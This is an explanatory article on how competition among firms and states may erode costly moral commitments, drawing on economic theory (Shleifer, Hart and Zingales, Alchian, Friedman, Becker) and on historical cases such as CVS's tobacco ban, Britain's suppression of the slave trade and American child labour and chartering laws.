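# Competitive selection against costly moral commitments among firms and states

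## How competition could remove moral commitments

Competitive selection against costly moral commitments is the idea that competition tends, over time, to reduce the number of firms, states and other organisations that give up money or power for their principles. Economists have argued this about companies, political scientists about states and, more recently, AI researchers about AI companies and AI systems. Giving up money or power for a principle leaves an organisation with less to invest, fight with or spend on buying out rivals, so organisations without the principle should come to own a growing share of the world. People who accept this reasoning still disagree about how large the effect is, how often something cancels it, and whether an organisation under pressure fails with its principles intact or drops them.

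In February 2014 the American drugstore chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its roughly 7,600 stores. Treu (2014), in *CVS pharmacies to stop selling tobacco products by October*, reported an expected loss of about $2 billion in sales a year, or 1.6% of revenue. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, called tobacco sales "inconsistent with our purpose". Two big rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, were still selling cigarettes five years later, when Wahba (2019), in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?*, described the pressure on them to stop.

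If CVS and Walgreens had been identical in 2014 except that CVS stopped selling tobacco, CVS's customers who smoke would have switched to Walgreens. Each year Walgreens would have had a little more money than CVS to open shops, cut prices or buy a smaller chain. Eventually most drugstores in the country would have been Walgreens, even though no manager had decided that tobacco sellers should win.

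The real chains differed in many other ways, and those differences mattered more. CVS's revenue rose 9.9% in 2014, to $139.4 billion, because growth in its pharmacy services business more than covered the lost cigarette sales, according to Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco*. This is evidence that CVS could afford to stop selling cigarettes, but not that stopping was profitable. Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its stores. CVS took over prescription files from 626 pharmacies and now runs 63 former Rite Aid locations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

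A costly moral commitment is a rule or aim that an actor keeps for moral reasons even though it lowers the actor's profit, power or speed. If CVS's managers had stopped selling tobacco only because they expected to earn more without it, that would have been an ordinary business decision. Their motives look mixed. The company said it had found ways to make up the lost profit, and its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, expected a "competitive advantage" in deals with physicians. Such a gain is an offset, meaning anything a commitment brings, such as customers, recruits or trust, that makes up for some or all of the loss it causes.

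Selection changes a population of actors because some types shrink, fail or are taken over while others grow. In adaptation, an actor survives but drops or weakens its commitment under competitive pressure. After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, being crowded out by Walgreens would have been selection, while bringing cigarettes back under competitive pressure would have been adaptation. Smokers could have bought cigarettes in either case, but the remedies differ. A charter that stops managers from dropping a commitment prevents adaptation but leaves the firm more exposed to selection, because it cannot survive by abandoning the commitment.

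### Four ways to lose a commitment

A firm or state with a moral commitment can fail, as when a firm goes bankrupt or a state loses a war and disappears. It can survive but grow more slowly than its rivals until it is negligible. It can come under new control, as when a buyer takes over the firm, a board dismisses the chief executive or a coup replaces a government. Or the same people can stay in charge and copy their rivals. Copying is adaptation and the other routes are selection, though dismissing a chief executive is selection among leaders, since the firm survives.

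In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Shleifer (2004) uses child labour to show how competition can spread unethical conduct. If children cost less to employ than adults, even after allowing for how much less they produce, a firm that hires them can cut its prices, and its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. Shleifer also describes a weaker effect in less extreme markets. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. When a rival's cheap labour pushes down the price of shoes, for example, an ethical owner's income falls, and the owner buys less ethical conduct without having become greedier.

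Takeovers can remove a scruple that most of a firm's owners share. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describe a firm that can make $100 cleanly or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. A shareholder votes for the clean method if the weight they give the damage, multiplied by $60, exceeds the $50 of lost profit. The weight must therefore be above five-sixths, where 1 means caring about the damage in full.

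Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole firm and announces that anyone who holds out will have to sell afterwards at $110. Each small shareholder, deciding alone, does better by selling. If the bid fails, the shareholder can buy back at $100 and keep the profit, and if it succeeds, $120 is better than $110. One small holding almost never decides the outcome, so the shareholder feels no responsibility for the pollution that follows. Everybody sells, and the bidder makes $30. The reverse bid does not happen, because a buyer who wanted to stop a firm polluting would pay $150 for it and then run it to make $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

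The two economists also think the drift is weaker than it once was. American court decisions have made it hard for a bidder to threaten shareholders who refuse to sell with a much lower price. Takeover defences called poison pills also in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote, so a majority with moral objections can refuse the bid. But directors can still cause the drift without a bidder if they believe, wrongly in the economists' view, that the law obliges them to maximise share value.

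Walgreens shows how hard it is to attribute a change in policy to new owners. The chain stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019 over worries about teenagers. The private equity firm Sycamore Partners later bought it, and by January 2026 some stores were selling vapes again, according to Bloomberg's *Walgreens Starts Selling Vapes for the First Time Since 2019* (2026). The takeover may explain the reversal, but the company pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised several vaping products since 2021, and Tobacco Reporter's *Walgreens Begins Selling Vapes Again* also mentions a struggling business in search of revenue. The old owners might have done the same under that pressure.

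### What selection needs, and how fast it works

Competition can select against a moral commitment only if the commitment's cost cuts into reinvestment, rivals do not bear that cost, differences between actors last, and there is enough time. If every firm changes its policy whenever the market shifts, the result is adaptation rather than selection, because there are no fixed types for competition to sort. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed selection models in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* because they thought organisations were hard to change. Hannan reasoned that customers and regulators value reliability, which comes from settled routines, and that these routines produce inertia (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). In the classical form of the theory, populations of organisations change mostly through foundings and deaths, according to Singh and Lumsden's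 review, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990). Moral commitments may be easier to change than routines, since a board can repeal a policy such as a tobacco ban in one meeting.

The need for time is a matter of arithmetic. Take two groups of firms, equal at the start, each with $100 of capital. The firms without the scruple earn $10 a year, pay their owners $5 and reinvest $5, so they grow 5% a year. The scruple costs the other group $1 a year. Its owners still insist on their $5, only $4 is left to reinvest, and the group grows 4%. After *t* years the scrupulous group's share of the total is

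1.04^*t* / (1.04^*t* + 1.05^*t*)

which comes to about 38% after 50 years and 13% after 200. The table gives the same calculation for cases in which offsets repay part or all of the lost dollar.

| Years | Offsets repay nothing (4% growth) | Half repaid (4.5%) | Three-quarters repaid (4.75%) | All repaid (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 100 | 28% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 28% | 38% | 50% |

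The last column depends on payouts to owners as well as on offsets. If the owners of the scrupulous firms accept $4 a year instead of $5, the firms reinvest $5 as their rivals do, and the gap closes just as completely. The commitment still costs $1 a year, but it reduces the owners' income instead of the firms' growth. A costly commitment therefore need not put a firm at a disadvantage in selection.

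Even in the worst column, competition removes the commitment slowly. The commitment takes up a fifth of all reinvestment, yet its holders still have more than a third of the market after 50 years. After 200 years they have grown to about 2,500 times their original size, and their rivals to about 17,000 times. Few firms keep any policy for two centuries, so slower growth alone does not explain well why a principle would disappear within a generation. Bankruptcy, takeover and copying can all remove it much faster. Slower growth matters most where the gap in growth rates is wide, or where a lead in size brings further advantages, as it may in war.

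Shleifer doubts the defence that companies like best, which is offsets, such as the public turning against child labour and paying more for shoes made by adults. He argues that in the short run "people want cheaper shoes", and that a subcontractor in a poor country who refuses to hire children will not survive long enough for opinion to shift.

Market power protects moral commitments more reliably. A firm with a famous brand earns more than it needs to stay in business, and can use the surplus to pay for a moral commitment. Shleifer's example is Nike, which protesters can push into refusing child labour because its brand earns it such a surplus, whereas a supplier without a known brand has none.

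Hart and Zingales complicate this by arguing that competition can reduce what shareholders give up when they act on principle. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pair of shoes costs $8 to make by a dirty method and $10 by a clean one. At a price of $12, choosing the clean method gives up $2 a pair. If competition drives the price down to $9, a clean firm would do better to close, which gives up only the $1 a pair that the dirty method would have earned. Shareholders may therefore be readier to vote against the dirty method as competition increases. But they would do so by closing the factory, so the market would still lose its clean producer. Hart and Zingales also grant that shareholders who want the company to survive, or who have become poorer, may vote the other way.

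Ownership and law can also protect a firm's moral commitments. Founders can keep voting control through a special class of shares, as at Google and Facebook, or leave a large block of shares to a charitable foundation, as at the brewer Carlsberg. American law offers the benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue social aims alongside profit, though Hart and Zingales doubt that courts can enforce such a vague duty. These arrangements guard against takeover and against the firm choosing to drop its commitments, but they don't bring in customers, so a protected firm can still go bankrupt.

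### Collective action problems and inherent disadvantage

A payoff table shows why one firm might copy another. Two shoe manufacturers, A and B, each decide whether to hire children, and both owners would rather that nobody did. The numbers rank how good each outcome is for each owner, counting both money and conscience, with A's number first.

| | B refuses | B hires children |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
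| **A hires children** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by refusing and 3 by hiring. If B hires, A gets 0 by refusing and 1 by hiring. Hiring is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both hire and get 1 each when they could have had 2. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which all would prefer that everyone kept a rule but each does better by breaking it. A race to the bottom is the same problem played out in steps, as rivals lower their standards in turn because each fears losing business or power to the others. One factory hires fourteen-year-olds and the other follows, then one of them starts hiring twelve-year-olds. In the end, the factories split the market much as before, but their workers are younger.

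Suppose instead that customers shun a firm if it is the only one hiring children, so that its payoff falls from 3 to 1.5. Each owner now does best by refusing, provided the other refuses too. This game is called Stag Hunt, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, considers cooperation more likely in it than in the Prisoners' Dilemma. If higher standards bring still larger rewards, there can be a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards in turn to attract customers, staff or approval. CVS's ban on tobacco sales did not start one. Ten years later, CVS Health's *Ten years ago, we left tobacco behind* still described the company as the only national drugstore chain without tobacco.

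A common rule is a standard that binds all competitors, by law, treaty or enforced agreement, so that none gains by breaking it. If a law adds a fine worth 3 for hiring children to the first table, an owner who hires them gets 0 against a rival who refuses and −2 against one who hires. An owner who refuses still gets 2 and 0 respectively. Both owners therefore refuse, and each gets 2 instead of the 1 they got without the fine, so both have reason to lobby for the law.

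If B's owner instead has no objection to child labour, and B's factory does better when both firms hire children than when neither does, only B's numbers change.

| | B refuses | B hires children |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A hires children** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

The same fine would still make both firms refuse, but B's payoff would fall from 2 to 1, so B has good reason to fight the law. Oye, a political scientist, calls this type of game Deadlock. At least one side prefers that everyone break the rule, so no agreement can benefit both. In the symmetrical version, with the numbers from Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, both players prefer that everyone break the rule.

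Deadlock explains why a rival may refuse a rule, but it does not by itself explain why the better-behaved side should be weaker. Explaining that requires an inherent disadvantage, one that comes from an actor's values and remains even when there is no collective action problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied the same distinction to the long-run future of AI.

Two investors can each earn 5% a year and still grow at different rates. One cares only about getting bigger and reinvests everything. The other gives a fifth of the income to the poor and grows at 4%. The growth table for firms applies equally to them, though neither has broken a rule or lowered a standard out of fear. Banning fraud, pollution or child labour would not change the gap. A tax that took a fifth of both incomes for the poor would close it, but the investor who wants only to grow would never agree to that tax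 and would keep looking for ways to repeal it or move the money out of its reach. The tax would work only if somebody had the power to impose it and keep it in force.

A government may have that power inside its own country, although Shleifer expects regulators to lose to cost-cutting competition wherever enforcement is weak. States have no government above them. In Oye's Cold War example, if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, no negotiator could have found a treaty that left both better off.

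## 1807 to 1938: the slave trade, factory hours and the first calls for common rules

Britain was the largest carrier in the Atlantic slave trade when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Royal Museums Greenwich counts about 1,340 slaving voyages from British ports between 1791 and 1800, which took nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas. Parliament expected other countries to follow quickly, but several passed bans and did little to enforce them. As with CVS when it later stopped selling cigarettes, rivals were ready to serve the customers Britain had turned away, but Britain, unlike CVS, spent sixty years trying to shut those rivals down.

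In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They chose the case because it was extreme, so it could show that a state can bear such a cost, but not how often states do.

### Patrols, treaties and mixed courts

During the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy could seize enemy slave ships under the ordinary laws of war, but it lost that right when peace came. In the *Le Louis* judgment of 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, held that no state could search and capture another's ships on the high seas in peacetime, even to free slaves. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) explains that Britain then needed a separate treaty with each slave-trading country to get its consent.

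Britain wanted treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. A mixed court, with judges from both countries, would decide whether to condemn a captured ship. Britain also wanted the courts to condemn ships that were plainly fitted out for slaving, since otherwise a captain was safe until the slaves were on board. In 1817 Portugal agreed to searches north of the equator only, and to mixed courts in Sierra Leone and Rio de Janeiro. A captured crew's chance of acquittal there depended partly on which country's judge heard the case.

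Slavers could avoid British searches by sailing under a flag that the treaties did not cover. France accepted searches in 1831, but they caused such anger that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. The United States refused until 1862, and many slavers sailed under its flag. According to Kaufmann and Pape, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850.

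Britain responded by spending more on naval patrols and relying less on other states' consent. It had fewer than ten ships on the West African station before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan have assembled new archival data on the patrols, and Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises their findings. At the peak, more than 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty, and over the campaign the navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. In 1839 Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament did the same for Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil had passed a law against the trade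 and begun to enforce it. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

Historians disagree about how much of this the navy achieved. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. Gwee and Tan find that the patrols had at best a modest effect and that the big fall came with the Brazilian law, which British pressure helped to bring about. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* gives more weight to Brazil, where imports boomed even after the country made the trade a crime in 1831. On this account, force worked in 1850 because the Brazilian state had become stronger and its leaders saw their interests differently. If so, a powerful state can push others towards a common rule, but it still needs their governments to be able and willing to enforce it.

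### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate the cost to Britain at roughly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They add up eight kinds of loss, each as a yearly average over the period.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
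| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The eight lines add up to 1.95%. The published total is 0.17 points lower, which is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, perhaps because those exports overlap with the goods sold to slave traders. The make-up of the total matters more than this difference. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05%. About three-quarters of the estimate is business that British merchants and shippers would have done without abolition, which nobody can observe directly. If their ships and capital were soon put to other uses, the true loss was smaller than the estimate.

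About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease and mostly in the navy's West Africa Squadron. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel over searches of ships also helped to deprive Britain of its French ally and pushed it towards Russia, its main rival, in 1845.

Sugar producers in the British West Indies lost the most. They could no longer import slaves, and from 1838 they had to pay free workers, while planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying Africans. British West Indian output fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. The selection argument describes this one industry quite well, because the producers under the moral rule shrank and lost their market to those without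 it.

For a time, import duties protected the colonies by keeping out foreign sugar, at a cost to British consumers of at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then equalised the duties, and slave-grown sugar came in. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. Britain had adapted by dropping a tariff that reduced the profits of slavery, while keeping its navy off the African coast.

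### Was it a sacrifice at all?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies were already in decline, and that ending the slave trade and then slavery helped British capitalism advance. If he was right, Britain acted for economic reasons and justified abolition on moral grounds, so we can learn little from it about whether a state can keep a moral commitment that puts it at a disadvantage.

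Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had killed a thriving part of its own economy. The figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher and others fit this account. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that share was rising. Sugar output reached a record in 1805. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just as Parliament voted for abolition. The colonies declined only afterwards, and Kaufmann and Pape call the thesis of an earlier decline discredited.

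Self-interest played some part. In 1806 the government presented a partial ban as a way to avoid strengthening French colonies that Britain had captured and might have to hand back. Once West Indian planters could not import slaves, they wanted the navy to stop their rivals from doing so. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hard, the planters had little political influence, and most British people stood to pay more for sugar if the campaign succeeded. Many also knew they would lose by it. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying they expected to lose exports to Africa.

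### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign by domestic politics. Its core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God punished nations as well as individuals, and they saw slavery as part of the same corruption as aristocratic rule at home, so losing trade mattered little to them by comparison. They were never a majority, but at times a governing party needed their support or wanted credit for their cause. In 1807 Conservatives found it easier to concede abolition than to reform Parliament. After the Reform Act of 1832 Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate, and the two main parties' vote shares differed by only 4 to 16 points in elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 a Whig government fell after it proposed to let in cheaper foreign sugar and 33 of its own MPs deserted it.

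The two political scientists call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists agreed on little besides slavery, so a party that allied with them got their support on that issue and some moral prestige in return for accepting the cost of their programme.

Competition between parties therefore protected Britain's commitment to suppressing the slave trade, even though competition between states made it expensive. A minister who withdrew the patrols might have saved money but lost office. In 1850 the MP William Hutt moved to end the patrols and lost, as Sullivan records in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Gwee and Tan examined the votes on the patrols and found that ideology was the main influence on support for them. Their finding agrees with Kaufmann and Pape on the strength of conviction, though not on party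 calculation.

Some British conservatives made an early version of the selection argument. They agreed that slavery was immoral but opposed abolition because a just country should not waste strength it might need against worse ones. Their fear was reasonable in principle, but they overestimated the danger. Suppose Britain's economy would have grown 2% a year by investing a tenth of its income, and that growth is proportional to investment. If the 1.8% loss fell proportionally on consumption and investment, growth would drop to about 1.96%, and after sixty years the economy would be about 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the whole loss came out of investment, growth would drop to 1.64%, and the economy would end up 19% smaller. That would be a serious loss, but Britain had a large lead, and it still had the world's largest navy in 1867. A state with rivals of equal strength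 could not have counted on the same result.

### The potters' petition and the Factory Acts

Many firms of similar strength competed in the Staffordshire potteries. In 1863, 26 of them, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. Marx quotes their reasons in *Capital Volume One* (1867). The owners deplored what long hours did to children, but said that competition kept any one firm from shortening the hours and that no agreement among the manufacturers would solve the problem.

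The petitioners were describing their own situation, which is the one shown in the first payoff table of the previous section. Marx used the petition to argue that competition forced owners to impose long hours whether they were kind or cruel.

The petition is good evidence of what the owners believed, but weaker evidence that a firm with shorter hours would have failed, because nobody tested this. Large firms may also have expected a law to hurt small competitors more than themselves. On Shleifer's account, a famous name like Wedgwood's should earn a firm enough surplus to pay for some scruples. Wedgwood's signature suggests that the surplus was too small or that the firm preferred not to spend it on shorter hours. Still, the owners were asking for a rule that would bind them too, and an owner who only wanted an excuse for long hours had no reason to do that.

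In 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts, which had begun with textile mills, to the potteries. The Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week and created inspectors to enforce the limit. Without inspectors, a mill owner who obeyed the limit would have been worse off than before the Act. The Act of 1847 cut the working day of women and of young people aged 13 to 18 to 11 hours from July 1847, and to 10 hours from May 1848.

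Few mill owners had asked for the 1847 law. Marx attributes it to years of agitation by workers, who found allies among Tories eager for revenge on the free traders. The free traders' leaders in Parliament, John Bright and Richard Cobden, were textile manufacturers and fought the bill. So some owners wanted a common rule and others wanted none, as in the second child labour table, where B's owner has no objection to hiring children. Within one country, this disagreement did not have to prevent a common rule, because Parliament could bind the unwilling owners too, and the people who pushed the law through did not own the mills.

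### Nations and American states as competitors

British factory laws did not apply to factories in other countries. To address this, the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany in 1919, set up the International Labour Organization (ILO). The organisation's constitution originated in Part XIII of the treaty (Oxford Public International Law, 2015). In the preamble, which the ILO still uses, the founding governments declared that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own.

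The preamble treats nations as facing the same competitive problem as the Staffordshire potteries. The remedy was much weaker than the one the potters got, because no parliament could legislate for all the nations. The ILO could draft conventions on hours or child labour, but a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the country most tempted to undercut its neighbours has the least reason to ratify.

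The United States had a national legislature above its states, but for twenty years its courts would not let it act. In 1916 Congress barred from interstate commerce the products of factories that had employed children under 14 in the previous thirty days, or had worked 14- and 15-year-olds more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case, *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government defended the law with a careful account of how a race to the bottom works.

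The government's lawyers said that when a state proposed to restrict child labour, its manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in neighbouring states. Legislatures had postponed or defeated bills for that reason, and had even repealed good laws. A state could not solve the problem by keeping out goods made by children, because its manufacturers would still have to compete with those goods in other states and abroad. The lawyers thought manufacturers were probably wrong to believe that child labour was cheaper, but said that this belief had been enough to hold the laws back. Competition can therefore weaken a rule that costs nothing if legislators think it is costly.

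The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that Congress could regulate trade between states but had no general power to make their economic conditions equal. The opinion also noted that every state had some law limiting child labour by 1918. In North Carolina, where the mill stood, the minimum age was 12. This counts against the simplest version of the race, in which states end up with no rules, but the states with lower standards had made it harder for others to raise theirs.

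Congress tried again with a tax on the profits of firms that employed children, and the Court rejected that in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 barred goods made with child labour from interstate commerce and set a general minimum age of 16. In 1941 the Court upheld the act and overruled *Hammer*. The lasting national rule came 22 years after the first, delayed by a dispute over who had the authority to make it.

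### Brandeis and the race of laxity

Five years before the 1938 act, a Supreme Court justice described the same pressure in company law. *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (Brandeis, 1933) defended a Florida tax that rose with the number of shops a chain owned. To explain why Florida might fear big companies, Brandeis recalled the time when American states had kept them small.

For much of the nineteenth century, states that chartered companies limited how much capital they could raise and what business they could do, and usually forbade them to own shares in other companies. Brandeis attributed these limits to fear that large companies might harm individual liberty and workers, and to a wish for equality of opportunity. New Jersey then began to sell charters with looser terms, which let companies own one another and do all their business outside the state.

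New York capped a company's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890, when it removed the ceiling after companies had started to leave for New Jersey. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law. He explained in a note on the bill, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed with the opinions, that without these concessions the company would incorporate in New Jersey. New York loosened its general law again later that year but still lost companies to New Jersey, which chartered 1,336 companies with over $2 billion of combined authorised capital in the first seven months of 1899. New York revised its law once more in 1901.

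"The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. The big industrial states gave up their limits because they had concluded that keeping them was futile, not because they had changed their minds about them. A company could take its charter elsewhere, and the strict state would lose both the revenue and the control. No state disappeared or lost a war, so the change came entirely through adaptation, and it was uneven. Pennsylvania kept its ceiling until 1905 and Missouri until 1927, and Texas still had one for certain companies when Brandeis wrote.

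Whether the race did harm depends on whether the old limits were useful. If large companies produce more cheaply, the limits may have been worth dropping even without the race. Brandeis thought it debatable whether efficiency grows with size, and blamed the giant companies for concentrating wealth and power in a few hands. The Court's majority accepted that Florida could charge a chain more as its number of shops grew, but struck down the extra charge for having shops in more than one county. A tax on shops was harder to escape than the old charter laws. A company could take a New Jersey charter without moving its business, but a shop serving Florida customers had to be in Florida, so the state could tax it without driving it to a laxer neighbour.

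## 1950 to 1979: the selection argument for firms and for states

The Staffordshire potters and the American legislatures of the 1890s knew what their rivals were doing and acted on it. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition could change how an industry behaves even if nobody in the industry understood what was happening. Milton Friedman made a bolder version of the argument in 1953. Their argument implies that competition would also remove scruples that cost money, though neither was writing about morals.

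### Survival by results

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms cannot maximize profit when the future is uncertain, although textbooks of the time assumed that they did. Each possible action has a range of outcomes, and the ranges overlap. A manager may prefer a project with a higher average return or one with less risk of a heavy loss, but neither is "the maximum". The market still selects among firms, because those that make a profit stay in business and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

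In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one it is can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, although no traveller knew which road to take or changed course.

In the business version of the argument, suppose wages rise, and every manager tells a survey that the firm will go on employing as many people as before, and does so. Firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The industry's average number of workers per machine therefore falls through selection, without any firm adapting, and a survey of managers would not detect it.

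Alchian argues that a firm has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, which is easier than maximizing profit, the textbook standard. He compares business to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm with a costly moral commitment can therefore survive as long as its rivals waste as much on something else, such as bad management. It becomes vulnerable when a well-run rival without the commitment enters the market.

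Alchian also warns against reading too much into survival. He borrows a model from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has kept strict principles for a century may likewise have survived by luck, and nobody can tell whether it did without knowing how many firms started with the same principles.

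Alchian then adds to the model that managers try to adapt. Since they cannot calculate the best action, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as the usual mark-up or advertising budget. They copy imperfectly, and sometimes a bad copy turns out better than the original. In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

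Imitation of this kind can spread or remove a moral rule for reasons that have little to do with its cost. If the most successful firm in a trade happens to have no scruples, others may drop theirs without checking whether scruples had held them back.

### Friedman's claim and Winter's conditions

Friedman's 1953 essay defended the assumption that firms maximise profit. He granted that managers do not solve equations, any more than an expert billiard player does, but argued that economists could treat them as if they did. He justified this partly by selection. He argued that a business that acts as a profit-maximiser would, even through habit or chance, prospers and gains the resources to expand. Any other business tends to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders add more. The passage appears in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal's special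 issue.

Friedman therefore claimed more than Alchian, as the same introduction points out, because Alchian expected only the relatively better firms to survive. The difference is large for moral commitments. A scrupulous firm can survive on Alchian's account if it keeps up with its rivals, whereas on Friedman's any firm that knowingly gives up profit will eventually fail unless somebody subsidises it.

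Sidney Winter asked when Friedman's conclusion would follow. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes this as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximisers. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that selection works only if successful habits persist and successful firms expand.

Suppose a manager chooses a supplier each year by tossing a coin, and this year the toss lands on a cheap one that employs children. The firm earns more and grows, but if next year's toss lands on a supplier that employs adults, the growth has not spread child labour. Or suppose a family firm uses the cheap supplier every year but spends all of its high profit on a country house. The firm stays the same size, so child labour gains no market share.

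*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews what economists have found since then. In the model closest to Friedman's idea, which Winter built with Richard Nelson, prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and firms grow out of retained earnings. Maximisers dominate in the long run. Each time economists have relaxed these assumptions, the result has become less certain.

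In Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's model, profits vary by chance, and owners who want the greatest value from their firm keep a limited reserve in it and pay themselves the rest. A run of losses eventually exhausts any such reserve. In a made-up example, a firm has a 60% chance each year of gaining $200 and a 40% chance of losing $100, and its owners withdraw everything above a $300 reserve. Three bad years in a row will bankrupt the firm, and the chance of that within sixty years is about 93%. If the owners started with $300 and never withdrew anything, the chance of the firm ever going bankrupt would be about 10%. So the firms that last longest are not the ones that do best for their owners. A firm that pays for a moral commitment out of its dividends and keeps a large reserve can outlast a firm that has no such commitment and pays out everything it can.

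Prices also change as firms grow, so a method's profitability depends on how many firms use it. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that this can keep selection from settling down and can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. For instance, if firms that hire children expand, they may bid up children's wages and shrink their own advantage.

Firms can raise money from investors as well as from profits, so which firms survive depends partly on which investors do. In markets where people can trade on every possible future event, Blume and Easley find that investors' survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, but not on their attitude to risk. An investor's giving, like a firm's scruple, therefore affects survival only if it cuts into saving. In less complete markets, even well-informed investors can disappear, because over-optimistic rivals push prices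 so high that the well-informed choose to save less.

### Becker's employers

In Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), some employers dislike having certain people around and will pay to avoid them. Becker measured the dislike by the amount an employer mentally adds to the wage of a worker from the disliked group.

Suppose men earn $20 an hour and women earn $15 for equally good work. An employer who would pay $3 an hour to avoid hiring women treats a woman as costing $18 and hires women anyway. An employer who would pay $7 treats her as costing $22 and hires men. The second employer pays $5 an hour more for the same work, or $100,000 a year for ten workers who each work 2,000 hours. A competitor without the prejudice keeps that money. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973: "Only the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely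 to Go Out of Business?*).

Competition can also close the wage gap without removing the prejudice. As unprejudiced employers expand, they compete for women and push up women's wages. If those wages reach $20, the same as men's, a prejudiced employer can hire only men at no extra cost, so the prejudice can persist.

An owner who hires adults when children would be cheaper pays more than rivals for the same output, and so does one who hires men when women would be cheaper. Competition works against both, whether or not their motives are admirable. Discrimination is therefore a useful test case for how competition affects scruples, and economists have studied it more closely than any other costly taste.

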